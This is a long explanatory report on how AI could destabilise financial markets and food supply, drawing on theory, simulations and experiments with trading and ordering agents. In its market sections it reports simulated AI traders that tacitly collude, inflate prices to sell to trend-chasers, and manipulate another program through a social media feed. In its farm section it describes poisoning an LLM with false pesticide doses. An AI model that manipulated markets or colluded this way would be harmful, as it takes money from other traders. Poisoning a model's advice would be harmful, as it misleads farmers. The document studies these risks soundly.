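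Faster traders might also correct mistakes sooner. If a bond falls too far, an AI system that notices can buy it within seconds and push the price back up. Research that Danielsson and Uthemann cite supports this for calm markets, where trading algorithms generally improve liquidity. But high-frequency market makers, which trade within fractions of a second, struggle more when several assets suffer shocks at once. Still, Cecchetti and colleagues note that after past flash crashes, prices quickly returned to their earlier levels and few institutions suffered.

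A crash that reverses quickly can still do harm if others react before prices recover. If a lender checks a fund's leverage at the end of each day, a crash that reverses in ten minutes won't force the fund to sell. If the lender's AI checks every second and demands repayment at once, the fund may have to sell at the bottom. Cecchetti and colleagues worry that AI could spread flash crashes beyond high-frequency traders by speeding up other parts of the financial system in this way. A recovery also requires buyers with money to spend, and in a crisis they may be under pressure to sell too.

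Human traders herd too. Danielsson and Uthemann date the first modern financial crisis to 1763, and in their model a market without AI can still collapse. AI traders should therefore be compared with how people would have behaved in the same market. Some economists think AI would do better, since people process information badly. Cecchetti and colleagues reply that better information processing would make markets more efficient only if markets were otherwise perfect.

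AI also has little effect on the game while few of the traders are AI agents. With the earlier numbers, the tipping point would be 0.1275 if 2% of traders were AI, compared with 0.125 if none were. The traders St. Clair interviewed for *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (2026) expect to keep their jobs for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships.

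Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England warned in June 2026 that AI agents "could amplify volatility in stress" if they all responded in the same way to similar prompts, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* (2026). Theory can't settle whether they would respond alike. The Bank of England is studying the question with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, according to Now Finance's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (2026).

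## How AI failures could interrupt the food supply

No model of how an AI failure would spread from farms to shops is as developed as economists' models of bank runs. The main theoretical work on food consists of scenarios, in which researchers reason from past accidents and how the technology works to what could go wrong. These scenarios can't show how likely a failure is or how much food it would destroy, and none of those below describes a shortage that AI has already caused. Simulations provide some numbers, but only for the ordering of stock.

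### What could go wrong on a farm

In a 2022 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Tzachor and colleagues sort the risks into three classes: poor data, systems that have too narrow a goal or reach only some farmers, and the use of AI on a very large scale. One of the team, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, argued in AIhub's *Considering the risks of using AI to help grow our food* (2022) for dealing with such risks while engineers are still designing the technology.

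Agricultural data mostly covers staples such as wheat, rice and corn. There is much less data on cassava, sorghum and other crops that the poorest farmers depend on, so an AI adviser may give those farmers worse advice. This would probably lead to poor harvests in places that already have little food. The harm to people there would be serious, but there would be little effect on supermarkets far away.

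Somebody could also corrupt the data deliberately. *Large language models can help boost food production* (De Clercq, Nehring and colleagues, 2024) describes how an attacker might "poison" an LLM by adding false pesticide doses to its training text. Farmers who asked for a dose would then get a wrong answer, stated confidently. The attacker would have to plant enough false text to outweigh the correct doses, and most farmers could still check the label on the container. The danger is greater where a machine sprays automatically or where farmers can't read the label. KissanGPT, an Indian service, gives spoken advice to farmers with poor literacy.

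A system with too narrow a goal could do damage while working exactly as its designers intended. In an article for The Conversation, Tzachor's team describe farm networks that prioritise short-term yield over the health of the land. Software that optimises only for yield could keep adding fertiliser and pesticide as long as they raised the harvest even slightly, regardless of the harm to soil and rivers. This damage would build up over years, so it would weaken the food supply gradually rather than interrupt it suddenly. The price of fertiliser would also limit its use, provided that the farmer had told the system to count costs.

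Machines that stop working are a faster danger. Self-driving tractors, robotic harvesters and automatic sprayers depend on networks, so a hacker or a faulty update could stop many of them at once. How much food would be lost depends on when the machines stop and for how long. If a region's harvesters need 10 days to bring in the wheat and the weather will hold for 14, a three-day shutdown causes no loss, but a seven-day shutdown leaves 30% of the crop in the field when the rain comes. The same seven days in winter would do no harm. Daigle and Odd's *Cybersecurity and Food-System Resilience in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* reports that criminals have already attacked food companies, and that in 2025 somebody remotely changed the temperature and humidity settings of a grain-drying silo in Canada.

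### One error on many farms

Farmers have mostly made different mistakes from one another, but AI could lead many of them to make the same mistake at once. Tzachor and colleagues imagine a region where every farm grows the same genetic variety and uses the same software to water, fertilise and inspect its crops. If the model is wrong or its sensors are badly calibrated, the software over-fertilises every field, which harms soil microbes, and harvests could fail across the region.

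Farms that rely on the same AI system can all lose crops in the same year. Suppose 1,000 farms of equal size each have a 2% chance per year of following advice so bad that they lose half their crop. If the farms use separate systems that fail independently, about 20 farms are hit in a typical year and the region loses about 1% of its harvest. If they all use one system, no farm is hit in 98 years out of 100, and in the other two the region loses half its harvest. The average loss is 1% either way, but food companies can plan for a steady 1% and would struggle to replace half a harvest at short notice.

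A loss on that scale would happen only if the advice was wrong for nearly every field, farmers or their machines followed it, and nobody noticed until it was too late. Plants that are short of water wilt within days, so the farmer can resume watering, but a badly chosen variety may not show until harvest. Decisions that farmers make once a season are therefore the riskiest to hand to a shared model. Suppliers could catch many errors by releasing each update to a few farms first. Tzachor and colleagues similarly suggest that developers try out new systems in "digital sandboxes", closely monitored test sites where friendly hackers also look for weaknesses.

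They also worry that farms will come to depend on a few machine-learning platforms, such as TensorFlow and PyTorch. This part of the argument is less convincing because both are toolkits for building AI models, and two models built with the same toolkit can give opposite advice. A security flaw in a toolkit could affect many products, but wrong advice about fertiliser doses would reach only farms that share a trained model or the service that sends out its instructions.

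De Clercq and colleagues draw a parallel with a case that did not involve AI, Sri Lanka's abrupt ban on chemical fertilisers. The ban forced the same change on farms across the country, and output fell drastically while food prices jumped. They suggest that poorly informed politicians might one day take such an idea from a chatbot. The case shows that one bad decision can cut a whole country's harvest, but it took a legal ban to make every farmer comply, and farmers could ignore the same advice from an app.

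### Bad years, uniform advice and efficiency

Many farms could make the same error without any hacker or broken sensor. *Artificial intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability* (Galaz, Centeno and colleagues, 2021) surveys AI in farming, forestry and fishing and identifies four systemic risks: biased systems that harm some groups, unequal access to the benefits, failures that spread from one part of a system to the next, and efficiency at the expense of resilience.

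AI models trained on past conditions can be biased, because climate change is altering those conditions, sometimes abruptly. Rival companies' models, if trained on the same historical records, could all be wrong about the same unusual year. Similarly, a model built for a large industrial farm with plenty of data may give damaging advice on a small one. Farmers can also misuse equipment that works properly. Many use precision technology to apply more nitrogen fertiliser instead of less, hoping for bigger yields.

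Tzachor and colleagues warn of agricultural "flash crashes", in which machines react to one another faster than people can step in. Such cascades are easier to imagine in ordering and transport than in a field. Software that places orders can pass on a mistake in seconds, while a bad signal usually has to persist for days before it does much harm to crops, because they grow slowly.

Galaz and colleagues think AI could gradually encourage farms to become larger and less diverse, because automation is most profitable on large farms. Land that grows a few high-yielding crops produces a lot in good years, but a drought or a new pest can do more damage there than on land with many species. The researchers say AI's effect will be hard to test because many other things also change how people use land.

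Yuan and Sun (2026), in *Identifying systemic risks and mitigation strategies of artificial intelligence in agriculture*, reviewed 125 papers and found concern that AI may give neighbouring farmers the same planting advice, leaving a region with a single crop. Even if the advice suited each farm, one disease could then hit them all. They also cite research in which models with over 98% accuracy could make serious errors about planting, watering and fertilising when moved to new surroundings. These are good reasons to expect bad advice, but they don't establish how much food would be lost as a result.

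### Ordering agents that overreact

Beyond the farm, food moves only when somebody orders it. If a shop sells slightly more than usual, it may order extra to be safe. Its wholesaler then sees a bigger increase in orders than the shop saw in sales and adds its own margin, so the factory sees a bigger increase still. Supply-chain researchers call this amplification the bullwhip effect and study it with the "beer game", in which players run the companies in a supply chain and order from one another.

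Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, gave AI agents all four roles in a supply chain: retailer, wholesaler, importer and overseas factory. On day 11 the agents learned that a typhoon had a 50% chance of closing the importer's port. On day 15 an update raised the chance to 70% or lowered it to 30%. Any closure would last from day 17 to day 19. Orders took four days to arrive, so the importer had to order by day 12 to receive goods before a closure.

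When the update was bad, a supply chain using a simple formula that matched the importer's extra stock to the expected loss ordered 14 extra units. Chains run by four recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI ordered between 12.5 and 46.8 extra units, and three of the four clearly over-ordered. In those three, retailers and wholesalers also stocked up, even though the port did not supply them directly. When every company stocks up, retailers can drain the importer's stock before the port closes.

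The warning raised average costs in all four AI chains, by between about 3% and 16%. Only the two largest increases, both with Anthropic's models, were statistically significant. Even when the port did close, the warning brought no measurable saving. The goods in the simulation were not food and did not spoil. Surplus fresh food would be thrown away, and if supplies were limited, one company's surplus would leave another short.

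Evidence from a single chain can't show what happens when rival supermarkets use the same wrong forecast, and no study here has tested this. Their errors would probably add up, much as trades do when funds follow the same signal. For example, if ten chains each sell 100,000 packs of chicken a day and their forecasts are typically wrong by 10,000 packs, independent errors would typically put the total off by about 32,000 packs. If all ten used the same forecast and it was 10% too low, they would be 100,000 packs short. Processors that could find 50,000 extra packs at short notice would usually cover the shortfall from independent errors, but only half of the shortfall from a shared one.

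Supermarkets that share a model might still order different amounts, because LLMs can answer the same question differently each time. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) ran the beer game 30 times under the same conditions. With GPT-5 mini, an older and smaller model than those in the typhoon study, the worst run cost more than twice the average. Differences between runs grew from the retailer up to the factory. A majority vote among 10 or even 100 answers did not fix this, which suggests the agents lacked a sound ordering policy and were not merely making random slips.

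Even so, supermarkets that use the same model could share a tendency to over-order. In Joo and colleagues' simulation, the three chains whose models over-ordered did so under all ten patterns of customer demand.

Supply chains can meet most customer demand even when orders swing widely. In *MANGO Arena* (2026), another simulated supply chain, the variance of AI retailers' orders was 7 to 25 times that of customer demand, which means the typical swing was roughly 2.6 to 5 times as large. A conventional ordering rule produced a variance ratio of 6 to 7. Although the agents were wasteful, the chains met at least 94% of customer demand in every game, including those with a fire at the supplier.

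### Food that nobody can release

Shops can also run out of food while supplies sit in a warehouse. Alzuhair describes how a missing digital record can hold up a shipment and how such a failure might unfold. Workers load the lorries, but their release codes do not work, so the drivers wait. Within days the inventory records no longer match the goods on the shelves. After about 72 hours, an estimate he bases on earlier incidents, people have to take over, but the company may have abolished its paper procedures and never trained them to work without the system. He calls this scenario a stress test, not a prediction.

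Refusing to release the food may be the right decision. Without a reliable record, a shop can't tell whether chicken stayed cold on the way or which packs a safety recall covers. A manager who lets every lorry through without these checks could cause an outbreak of food poisoning on top of the shortage. The main weakness is the lack of a slower way to make the same checks.

The amount of food that gets out then depends on how many workers are trained to check lorries by hand. Suppose a depot normally sends out 240 lorries a day and each check takes 20 minutes. One worker can clear 24 lorries in an eight-hour shift, so five trained workers can clear 120, half the usual number. Training five more could allow the depot to send out all 240.

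Skills fade when people don't use them. De Clercq and colleagues cite an analysis of 161 airline incidents between 2007 and 2018, in which 73 were related to pilots' dependence on autopilot. Some participants in the workshops behind *AI through the looking glass* feared the same could happen in farming. They thought farmers who adopted AI and could not maintain it would be unable to go back to farming without it, and a widespread power cut or hack could then endanger the whole food system. This concern fits a highly automated greenhouse better than a wheat farm whose owner still knows when to sow.

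### How long the shelves would last

A short formula links a failure at the depot to an empty shelf. Let S be the stock in the shop, measured in days of normal sales. Let k be demand and f be deliveries, each as a multiple of normal. Every day the shop sells k days' worth of stock and receives f days' worth, so its stock falls by k − f. If demand is greater than deliveries, the stock lasts:

S / (k − f) days

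Three days of stock would last two days if demand doubled and deliveries fell by half, since 3 / (2 − 0.5) = 2. These figures are illustrative, as are those in the table, which also starts with three days of stock.

| Demand | Deliveries | Days until the shelves are empty |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Half | 6 |
| Normal | None | 3 |
| Double | Normal | 3 |
| Double | Half | 2 |
| Double | None | 1.5 |

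Doubled demand empties the shop as fast as a complete halt in deliveries. Whether restoring deliveries within Alzuhair's 72 hours is soon enough therefore also depends on how people shop. If deliveries halve but people shop normally, half the stock is left when staff restore the flow of food after three days. If people also double their purchases, the shelves will have been empty for a day by then. Limiting purchases per customer might therefore help as much as getting more lorries moving.

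The formula treats demand and deliveries as constant, but both would change. People who have filled their cupboards soon buy less. Milk and bread would run out earlier than tinned soup. Some people would still be eating after the shelves emptied, because the extra food would be in their kitchens and the shop would still receive half its normal deliveries each day. Households that can't afford to stock up would suffer first.

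*Potential Pathways and Solutions to Acute Food System Crisis in the UK* (Bridle, Smith and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews, surveys and workshops with 31 experts on the UK food system. The experts chose three possible triggers for a crisis: a cyberattack, extreme weather and a major international conflict. They included public anxiety in their definition of a crisis because they thought it more likely to cause sudden trouble than the direct effects of a shortage. In their scenario, fear of unsafe or inadequate food could lead to violence. An accidental AI failure is not among the triggers, but shoppers may not know or care whether a shortage came from a cyberattack or a faulty update. The study collects informed opinion and does not estimate how likely these events are.

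### Varied farms and staggered harvests

A single AI error could much more easily cause a local food shortage than a worldwide one. Farms differ in soil, climate, crops and equipment. These differences make a model unreliable in a new region and make it harder for one model to run farms everywhere. Many small farms use no AI. A mistake that ruins irrigated corn in one country may have no effect on rain-fed rice in another.

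Harvests also come at different times. When a faulty system damages a crop in the northern hemisphere, farmers in the south can still change what they plant, and the supplier has a chance to correct the error before the next northern season. If a country that grows a tenth of the world's wheat loses a fifth of its crop, the world loses 2% of its wheat. Prices could rise by more than 2%, depending partly on grain reserves. According to Paulus and colleagues, the world produced 2,985 kilocalories of food per person per day in 2022, which is enough to feed everyone if it reaches them.

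This protection has limits. Bridle and colleagues point out that a few large "breadbaskets", such as the United States, Brazil and Russia, grow much of the world's food. Big commercial farms there are also the most likely to use AI. Paulus and colleagues report that farm suppliers are concentrated too, with six companies controlling 78% of the market for agricultural chemicals and six controlling 58% of the seed supply. Some of these companies already offer farmers advice. Bayer, which sells both seed and chemicals, does so with an LLM. If farmers come to rely on their seed suppliers for advice, the advice could become as concentrated as the seed supply. A global surplus of grain would also do little to help a British supermarket that needs fresh chicken within days.

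AI can also make the food supply more resilient. In Long and colleagues' best set-up, AI agents cut supply-chain costs by up to 80% compared with teams of students playing the same game. A spending cap, which stops an agent from placing a huge order, reduced costs by 25% to 41% for three of the models. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) found that teams of identical AI agents still amplified orders up the chain, but their orders varied much less than those of human players. Replacing people with AI could therefore make supply steadier in ordinary weeks, even if it made disruptions worse in some rare weeks.

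AI can also improve warnings of food insecurity. De Clercq and colleagues describe a study of 11 million news articles in which adding their text improved predictions of food insecurity up to 12 months ahead. A year is long enough to ship grain or plant a different crop. People would still have to respond in proportion to the warning, which most of the ordering agents in the typhoon simulation failed to do.

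## Experiments with AI agents in simulated markets and bank runs

Economists have tested AI investors much as Joo and colleagues tested ordering agents, by putting them in a simulation and recording what they do. The algorithms and language models in these experiments often make choices that are not best for their owners, whereas Danielsson and Uthemann's theory of runs assumes that every AI trader does what is best for its owner.

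### A fund that investors can leave

In the European Central Bank bulletin *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment on whether AI investors would start a run on a fund. They compared two kinds of AI, Q-learning and large language models (LLMs). Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, keeps a running score for each action in each situation and usually takes the action with the highest score. An LLM reads a description of the situation and reasons about what to do. The full design is in their working paper, *Ex Machina*.

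Fifty investors each hold a share in a fund, worth, say, £1. Twenty of them never sell. The other 30 decide, without knowing what the rest will do, whether to take £1 now or stay until the fund's investments mature. At that point every £1 still invested pays £2θ, where θ is a number up to 1 that measures how healthy the investments are. To raise £1 for somebody who leaves, the fund has to sell £1.25 of investments, because it sells in a hurry, and the investors who stay bear the loss. If W investors leave, each one who stays gets:

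2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

When θ is below 0.5, an investor does best to leave whatever the others do. Above about 0.77, staying is best even if all 29 other active investors leave. Between those values, the best choice depends on what the others do, so a run can happen just because investors expect one.

Anand and colleagues also ran a version with default risk, in which the investments pay £2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise. The average payoff is the same as before, so an investor who cares only about averages should make the same choices.

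Each Q-learning investor played 500,000 rounds, and the researchers repeated the training 25 times. The LLM investors were 30 separate runs of one model, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1, all with the same instructions. Each made one decision, with no practice rounds.

| Version of the game | Q-learning investors | LLM investors |
|---|---|---|
| No default risk | All leave when θ is below about 0.56, and all stay above it | Some leave and some stay when θ is between 0.5 and 0.77 |
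| Default risk | Nearly all leave until θ reaches about 0.85 | Almost the same as without default risk |
| No default risk, and each investor has a private estimate of θ that can be wrong by 0.05 | More leave than theory predicts, but some stay | Close to what theory predicts |

The bulletin's warning about panic runs depends on default risk, because without that risk the Q-learning investors ran in only a small part of the range where a run was possible.

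A needless run leaves every investor worse off. At θ = 0.8, all 50 investors get an average of £1.60 each if nobody leaves. If all 30 active investors leave, the fund sells £37.50 of its £50 of investments to pay them. The remaining £12.50 grows to £20 on average, so the other 20 investors get £1 each, the same as those who ran.

### How an algorithm learns to run

After each round, a Q-learning investor updates the score of the action it took. In this experiment, the new score was 90% of the old one plus 10% of the latest payoff. Leaving always pays £1, so the score for leaving soon settles at 1. When θ = 0.8, the score for staying should be about 1.6 as long as the others stay too, and the algorithms learned this at first.

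Each default pays nothing, which cuts the score for staying by a tenth. Five defaults in a row lower it from 1.6 to 1.44, 1.30, 1.17, 1.05 and then 0.94, which is below the score for leaving. The chance of five defaults in any particular five rounds is about 1 in 3,000, but the training is long enough that such a run is likely at some point.

From then on the investor leaves, and since leaving always pays £1, it gets no new evidence about staying. If the others were still in the fund, staying once would raise the score back above 1. But the investor now stays only when it picks an action at random, and the experiment reduces random picks over time, from nearly every round at the start to fewer than 1% of rounds at the end. By then it stays about once in 300 rounds. Psychologists and economists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burned by a hot stove lid will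 avoid cold ones too.

The mistake also spreads, because each investor who leaves reduces the payoff for those who stay. If the other 29 have left, staying at θ = 0.8 pays only £1.05 on average, and a single default is enough to push the score for staying below 1. A default also affects everyone who stayed in that round, so many investors learn the same wrong lesson at once.

Anand and colleagues changed several settings to see what drove the result. Giving the latest payoff less weight delayed the run without removing its cause. Smaller losses helped more. When a default paid 75p instead of nothing, with the average payoff unchanged, the value of θ at which the algorithms stopped running on the fund fell by about 0.2. When the fund could run out of cash and turn away some of those trying to leave, the algorithms ran until θ was about 0.95.

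A firm could avoid the problem by letting its algorithm keep experimenting, although experiments with real money are expensive. It would also have a strong reason to look for the problem, because an algorithm that takes £1 when £1.60 is available loses money for its owner. Testing would probably reveal such a crude error, but a milder version would be harder to spot in a market where nobody knows the right answer.

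### Why identical LLMs disagreed

The LLM investors did not learn from past rounds, so they could not learn the wrong lesson from a default. They calculated average payoffs accurately. At θ = 0.55, for example, the exact break-even point is 13.3 other investors leaving, so staying is worthwhile only if no more than 13 leave. The break-even figure in the LLMs' written reasoning averaged 13.6.

The agents made different predictions about how many others would leave. Some stayed because they predicted that everyone would choose the outcome that was best for the group. Others left because they predicted that the other agents would be cautious, or assumed that each was equally likely to stay or leave. The researchers had set the model's randomness to zero, but tiny numerical differences between runs still led to different reasoning.

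This is evidence against the simplest fear about shared models, that firms with the same LLM and the same information will all sell together. But it is not much of a safeguard, because the copies disagreed only when the game had no single right answer. When θ was low enough to make leaving correct, they all left. A fund manager would also struggle to decide how much cash to hold if withdrawals could range from a few to a rush.

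Private estimates of θ made the LLMs more consistent, as all 30 then reasoned that the others would leave if their estimates fell below some cut-off. This is also the solution in Danielsson and Uthemann's theory. At θ = 0.55, 16 left and 14 stayed, because their estimates differed. Anand and colleagues suggest private information as a remedy for the lack of coordination. It would make withdrawals easier to predict but would not prevent runs. The theoretical cut-off is about 0.57, so investors would still leave some funds that would have paid more than £1 if everybody had stayed.

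The wording of the instructions also affected the results. When the researchers described the same game as a choice between "Action A" and "Action B", without mentioning a fund, fewer LLMs chose the equivalent of leaving. The LLM results come from one model and only three repetitions, and the researchers never put LLMs and Q-learning investors in the same fund.

### Trading less to earn more

Algorithms can also learn behavior that makes money for their owners at other people's expense, and a firm has much less reason to correct this. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market where a few speculators, each a Q-learning algorithm, know what an asset is worth. The speculators trade with a market maker, with investors who ignore news about the asset's value, and with "noise traders", who buy and sell for unrelated reasons.

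A speculator makes money from the gap between an asset's price and its true value, but its own orders narrow that gap. Suppose two speculators know that a share priced at £100 is worth £110, and every 100 shares they buy in total raises the price they both pay for all their shares by £1. If each buys the amount that earns it the most given what the other buys, both buy about 333 shares and earn about £1,110 each. If both buy only 250, they earn £1,250 each. But either could then buy 375 instead and earn about £1,410, leaving the other with about £940.

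The algorithms learned to resist this temptation without communicating, which regulators have generally assumed people cannot do. They did so in two ways, depending on how much noise trading there was.

When there was little noise, the algorithms learned a price-trigger strategy. A speculator can't see its rivals' orders, but it can see the price. If one speculator buys too much, the price rises further than expected and all of them start trading aggressively, which lowers everyone's profits. Each algorithm learned by trial and error that a big order leads to a period of lower profits. To do this, it only had to remember the price and the asset's value from the previous round.

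When a market is very noisy, traders can infer little about their rivals' actions from an unusual price. Dou and colleagues prove that perfectly rational speculators could not sustain a price-trigger strategy in such a market. The algorithms still held back from trading aggressively, because of a bias that the researchers call "artificial stupidity" and that closely resembles the hot stove effect. Large orders have the most variable payoffs. After a bad streak, an algorithm stops placing them, so it never gets the results that would correct its low estimate of their value. After a good streak, it keeps placing them, and later results correct its high estimate.

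So similar biases produced a run in one experiment and higher profits in the other. An investor who withdraws from the fund makes staying worse for the other investors, whereas a speculator who trades less leaves more profit for its rivals.

This harms other traders. In the example, the price rises to only £105 when the speculators hold back, compared with about £106.70 when they compete, so it stays further from the true value of £110. In the simulations, collusion also reduced liquidity.

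Goldstein (2026) reports in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that collusion appeared only when noise was low or high, not in between. Dou and colleagues call their study a proof of concept, and they gave all the speculators the same algorithm with the same settings. They argue that real firms would end up with similar algorithms anyway, partly because any firm that upgraded would push its rivals to upgrade too, until nobody made much profit. This is doubtful, because the first fund to upgrade could make a lot of money before the others caught up.

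Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement, and the researchers say there was none. Traders get worse prices whatever the behavior is called, but the word matters legally because regulators usually look for evidence of communication or intent. Goldstein thinks regulators may need a different approach for algorithms.

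He also regards such simulations as quite a reliable guide to real markets, because algorithms have no awareness of being in an experiment. Such awareness can change how people behave, which is a common objection to laboratory experiments on them. But an algorithm's behaviour depends on market conditions, as the effect of noise shows, and real conditions change in ways the simulation leaves out. Reinforcement learning has at least reached real exchanges, since US regulators have approved a Nasdaq order type that uses it.

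### Planning agents and investors who chase prices

The speculators in that study only reacted to past results. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a follow-up with algorithms that can also plan, by predicting how a trade now will affect the market later. The simulated market includes investors who chase trends and arbitrageurs with a limited ability to bet against prices that are too high.

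When good news arrives, the planning algorithms buy heavily at the same time, push the price above the asset's true value and then sell to the trend-chasers. Goldstein's slides (2026) describe the result as a "crash-like reversal".

This is harder to coordinate than trading less. Suppose the speculators bought at £100, the share is worth £110 and its price has reached £130. Whoever sells first gets close to £130, while the rest have to sell into a falling market. Each speculator therefore has the most reason to stop cooperating when the bubble is largest. If no large bubble forms, the others have no good way to punish one that stopped cooperating. The algorithms solved both problems with a more complex set of price triggers, again without communicating.

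The AI agents learned this strategy when trend-chasing was strong. They can also use it in reverse, selling together until the price is too low and then buying back. In a real market, a fall like that could force funds that trade with borrowed money to sell, so this study is more relevant to a crisis than the one on collusion. Whether the fall would be large enough to do this is conjecture. Goldstein describes both studies as works in progress.

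Algorithms can also move prices by changing what other traders read. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on LLM traders, includes a simulation in which a reinforcement-learning trader controlled an LLM that posted on a social media feed. The trader increased its profit by about 50% by learning to manipulate a second trading program that followed the feed's sentiment. The Financial Stability Board's example of a system that spreads false stories for profit is therefore no longer purely hypothetical, though the simulated trader manipulated another program rather than a person.

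### Whether LLM traders follow the crowd

Hansen and Lee (2025) found that LLMs tended not to herd, even though they learned from text written by people, who do. Their US Federal Reserve working paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated a 2009 experiment on 32 finance professionals in London, with four LLMs from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon in place of the people.

In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Each trader gets a private signal, white for good news or blue for bad, which is right 70% of the time. Traders also see the current price and the earlier trades. They herd if they ignore their own signal and copy what most earlier traders did.

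In one version, the price fully reflects earlier trades, so traders always do best by following their own signal. The LLMs did this in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. In the other version, the price adjusts slowly and herding is sometimes profitable, but the LLMs still followed their signal 97% of the time, compared with 51% for the professionals. The LLMs ignored their signals in at most 9% of decisions, against around 20% for people, and when they traded regardless of the signal, they went against the crowd.

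The LLMs' independence came partly from a mistake. In nearly two-thirds of their decisions, they valued the asset using only their own signal and ignored the information in earlier trades. In one round, the price had fallen to 15.52, and two LLM traders were willing to buy even if their signal was bad. They reasoned that a bad signal still left a 30% chance that the asset was worth 100, so its expected value was 30. Combining the bad signal with the information in the price gives an expected value of about 7, so a trader with a bad signal should have sold.

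This mistake costs money, so firms have a reason to correct it. When Hansen and Lee told the LLMs when herding was the best choice, the models herded in 47% of decisions in the version of the experiment where herding can be profitable. Their average payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. A firm that tunes an LLM for profit may therefore train it to herd, even if the original model did not.

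When the researchers also changed the colours, using green for good news and red for bad, the results were much the same. When they reversed these colours, a quarter of all decisions were plainly wrong, because one of the models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got every decision backwards. Its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was hardly affected.

Hansen and Lee deliberately did not study whether firms using the same model would trade alike. Each of their traders received a separate signal, so their trades varied when they followed those signals. If all of them had received the same news, following it 97% of the time would have made nearly all of them trade the same way. The experiment therefore tested imitation, which is only one way a market can become one-sided.

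Other studies did find LLMs that followed others. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* cites one in which models copied analysts' ratings that appeared in their prompts, and another in which traders with similar prompts behaved similarly. Song's *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets* links herding to agents that look up the same information. Groups of LLMs also moved towards the majority in an experiment described in PsyPost's *artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, but the "opinions" were random letters, so the agents had no other basis for choosing.

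These findings may conflict less than they seem to, because the LLMs had different kinds of information. An LLM with a clear signal of its own tends to use it, while one with an expert's rating may copy the rating, and one with no information follows the group. Traders who use LLMs will probably give them much the same news and analysts' reports as other traders do, which is closer to the experiments that found herding than to the Federal Reserve's. But the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure that the information explains the results.

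### Bubbles that appear in some simulations and not in others

Studies of price bubbles disagree in a similar way. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) tested LLMs in a type of experiment where people reliably produce bubbles and crashes, even though they know the asset's fundamental value. The LLMs mostly traded close to that value, with only a slight tendency towards bubbles, whether all the traders were copies of one model or different models competed. Their strategies also varied less than people's.

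By contrast, *AI Agent Observability in Finance* reports that TwinMarket, a simulation with up to 1,000 LLM investors, did produce bubbles. Optimism spread among the investors and pushed prices up, and the higher prices seemed to confirm the optimism. The results probably differ because of what the agents knew. Agents can easily avoid a bubble when their instructions give the asset's value, but real investors have to estimate it.

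Some researchers use LLMs to study how AI traders would behave, while others use them as stand-ins for human investors. *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (2025) takes the second approach. An LLM decided whether to buy or sell, while fixed rules set the price and size of each order. The simulation reproduced a pattern from real markets that older models had missed, in which assets near their all-time high tend to do worse afterwards. This suggests that LLMs can imitate some human biases, but it doesn't show that a bank's AI trader would have them.

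LLMs also don't consistently imitate human investors well. In *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026), agents traded in year-long simulations and could change their investment style every ten trading days. Their changes only partly matched what theories of human investors predict. Another Federal Reserve paper, reported by Investment Executive, found that LLMs make simple economic decisions much as people do, but that their behaviour is easy to alter. However, when Hansen and Lee told their LLMs to act as a greedy and fearful human, a professional trader or a robo-adviser, the instructions made almost no difference. A regulator can't assume that an instruction to be cautious will work in every setting, or that a model will behave the same way under a different prompt.

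### Project Logos

Central banks have begun running their own experiments. The Bank of England told Parliament in April 2026 that it was testing AI's risks with scenarios and simulations, and that work on trading agents would focus on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Two months later, it joined the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in launching Project Logos, in which LLMs manage simulated portfolios. The two banks launched the project because firms that rely on the same LLMs may make more similar decisions, and because existing methods may not predict how the models will behave, according to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026).

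According to BIS's *Project Logos* summary, the researchers plan to compare LLM agents with simple programs that follow fixed rules. The comparison is useful because a crash in a simulation full of LLMs doesn't show that the LLMs caused it. If programs with fixed rules crash the same market, the cause may be borrowing or a lack of buyers. They also want to find out what makes the agents' trades move together, whether this amplifies shocks when a market is already under stress, and how to change the agents' behaviour.

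No results seem to be public yet. BIS listed the project as ongoing when it launched in June, and plans to publish a report. The most useful result would be a measure of how much more similar portfolios become when their managers use the same model, because neither the surveys of firms nor the experiments above measure this.

### From simulated markets to real ones

None of these experiments involved real money, which affects both how an algorithm learns and how much its mistakes cost. If each of the 500,000 rounds in the European Central Bank experiment were one trading day, the training would take about 2,000 years. A high-frequency trader could make that many trades much faster, but a fund that makes a few decisions a day would have to train its algorithm on past prices or in a simulator. If firms used the same simulator, their algorithms could learn the same flawed behavior before making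 any real trades.

People could also step in during a real run, but nobody in the fund game can suspend withdrawals, switch off an algorithm or lend the fund cash until its investments mature. Anand and colleagues recommend circuit breakers and similar safeguards but did not test them. A pause could help a great deal if it gave managers time to notice that the fund was healthy. It would help less with Q-learning investors whose scores for staying were already too low, since they would still withdraw when the pause ended.

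Real markets also mix people, simple programs, learning algorithms and LLMs, with different goals and amounts of money. This variety can steady a market, but it also lets planning algorithms exploit trend-chasers. Anand and colleagues suggest future research on mixed groups of Q-learning and LLM investors.

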